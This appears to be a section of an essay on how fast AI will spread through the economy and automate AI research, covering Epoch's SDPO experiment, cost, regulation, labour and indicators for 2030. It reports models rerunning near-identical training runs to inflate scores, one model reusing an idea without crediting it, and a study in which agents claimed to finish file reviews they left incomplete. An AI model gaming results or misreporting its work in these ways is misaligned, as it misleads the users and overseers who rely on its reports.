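A month before METR's assessment, Epoch published evidence on whether AI can do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

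GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied ideas it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they had written in their notes that this would inflate the result.

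Two newer models probably had SDPO in their training data but still didn't match the original. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It rebuilt part of SDPO but didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. These models struggled to carry out a good idea even when they didn't have to come up with it.

Epoch's result is compatible with METR's. A company can double its pace if AI writes code and runs experiments for human researchers who choose the ideas, whereas Epoch tested AI without those researchers. But the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI that can do without them, and these models failed at that step. The test was also hard, because its standard was a single successful paper, while most human research ideas come to nothing. Owen and Bye themselves describe progress as exceptionally fast, so a failure in October 2026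 is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027.

### Which barriers would fall?

Cost would fall the most. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A general model also spreads its development cost over millions of users, which removes most of the problem that kept vision systems out of bakeries. Firms would still have to pay for cameras, robots and other equipment, and for people to check the results.

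How much firms would need to reorganise is harder to judge. An AI that could do everything a clerk does, on the clerk's own screen, would require far less redesign of the workplace than electric motors did, because a firm could treat it like a new employee. However, no AI available today is good enough for that at Epoch, and a firm that only replaced clerks with AI would save on wages but miss the larger gains from changing how it works.

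A more general system isn't necessarily more reliable. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files. The models left some files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed to have finished or didn't mention the unread files. So in about 55% of all runs, the user got a misleading account of unfinished work. Employers can't cut back on checking, already the main expense, if they can't trust the system's reports. Developers have strong reasons to fix this, and better models may well do so. A fix would probably speed up adoption more than another gain in ability.

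Approval may become harder, because a general-purpose model has no defined use for regulators to approve. AI could prepare an application in days, but a trial like the Swedish one would still take years. Liability would also remain. If more firms relied on the same few models, insurers would face a greater risk of simultaneous claims. But clearly safer AI would strengthen negligence claims against firms that did not use it.

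Labour relations could become more difficult, because workers have more reason to resist a system that can take over a whole job than one that takes over a few tasks. A German works council or a dockworkers' union would keep its legal and contractual powers however good the software was, but a new firm with hardly any employees would have no such body to negotiate with.

People might quickly relax licences, liability rules and labour contracts if AI became good enough, as Utah has begun to do for prescriptions. They might also tighten these rules if capable AI frightened them, so greater ability could raise or lower C, the permitted fraction of the work.

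### Where narrow systems may persist

A general model is a poor choice for some work that it could easily do. A bottling line that fills ten bottles a second for 6,000 hours a year and photographs each one produces 216 million pictures a year. If a general model cost a tenth of a cent per picture, inspection would cost $216,000 a year. A small vision model on a cheap processor next to the camera would cost little more than its electricity. It would also return results within milliseconds and keep working when the internet connection failed.

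Makers of certified equipment, such as medical scanners or train braking systems, want software that stays the same for decades, because they have to show that a particular version is safe and a significant change can mean testing it again. GPT-3, by contrast, was on sale for less than four years. Narayanan and Kapoor write that for the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build tightly limited tools and leave people in charge of the whole plant.

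General models could increase the number of narrow ones. Engineering accounts for most of the cost of a vision system for a single firm, and a model that writes code and labels pictures can do part of that work. If it cut the engineering cost by 90%, the minimum viable scale of the bakery's system would fall from about 220 bakers to about 22. Industry in 2050 may well use billions of small, cheap, specialised models that general models built and maintain.

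### What to look for by 2030

The AI Futures Project's forecast is the easier one to check. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, the group was wrong about 2027, regardless of what has happened in the rest of the economy.

Slow adoption alone would not prove Narayanan and Kapoor right. If models in 2030 still fail Epoch's employee standard, firms will have had a good reason to hold back, and we will not know whether institutions can slow the spread of AI that meets it. Their argument can be properly tested only if AI becomes able to do most office work. The following figures would then help show who was right. The thresholds for hours come from Karger and colleagues' survey, and the others are rough judgements.

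| American measure | Latest figure | In 2030, would favour slow diffusion | In 2030, would favour fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | About 3% (2024) | About 10% | Above 24% |
| AI-using firms that changed nothing else to use it | 64% (winter 2025–26) | More than half | Less than a quarter |
| Firms reporting that AI cut their employment in the past six months | 2% (winter 2025–26) | Below 5% | Above 15% |
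| Authorised medical devices that use language models | None known (September 2026) | A few, each for one use | Many, some for broad uses |

The market share of firms founded after 2025 reflects jobs that AI takes over completely, which the first measure misses. If insurers, law firms and software companies built around AI from the start are taking customers from older rivals by 2030, slow reorganisation inside existing firms will matter much less to the forecast for 2050. If the new firms have faced the same licensing rules, liability and cautious customers as everyone else, better models alone will probably not speed up the spread of AI.
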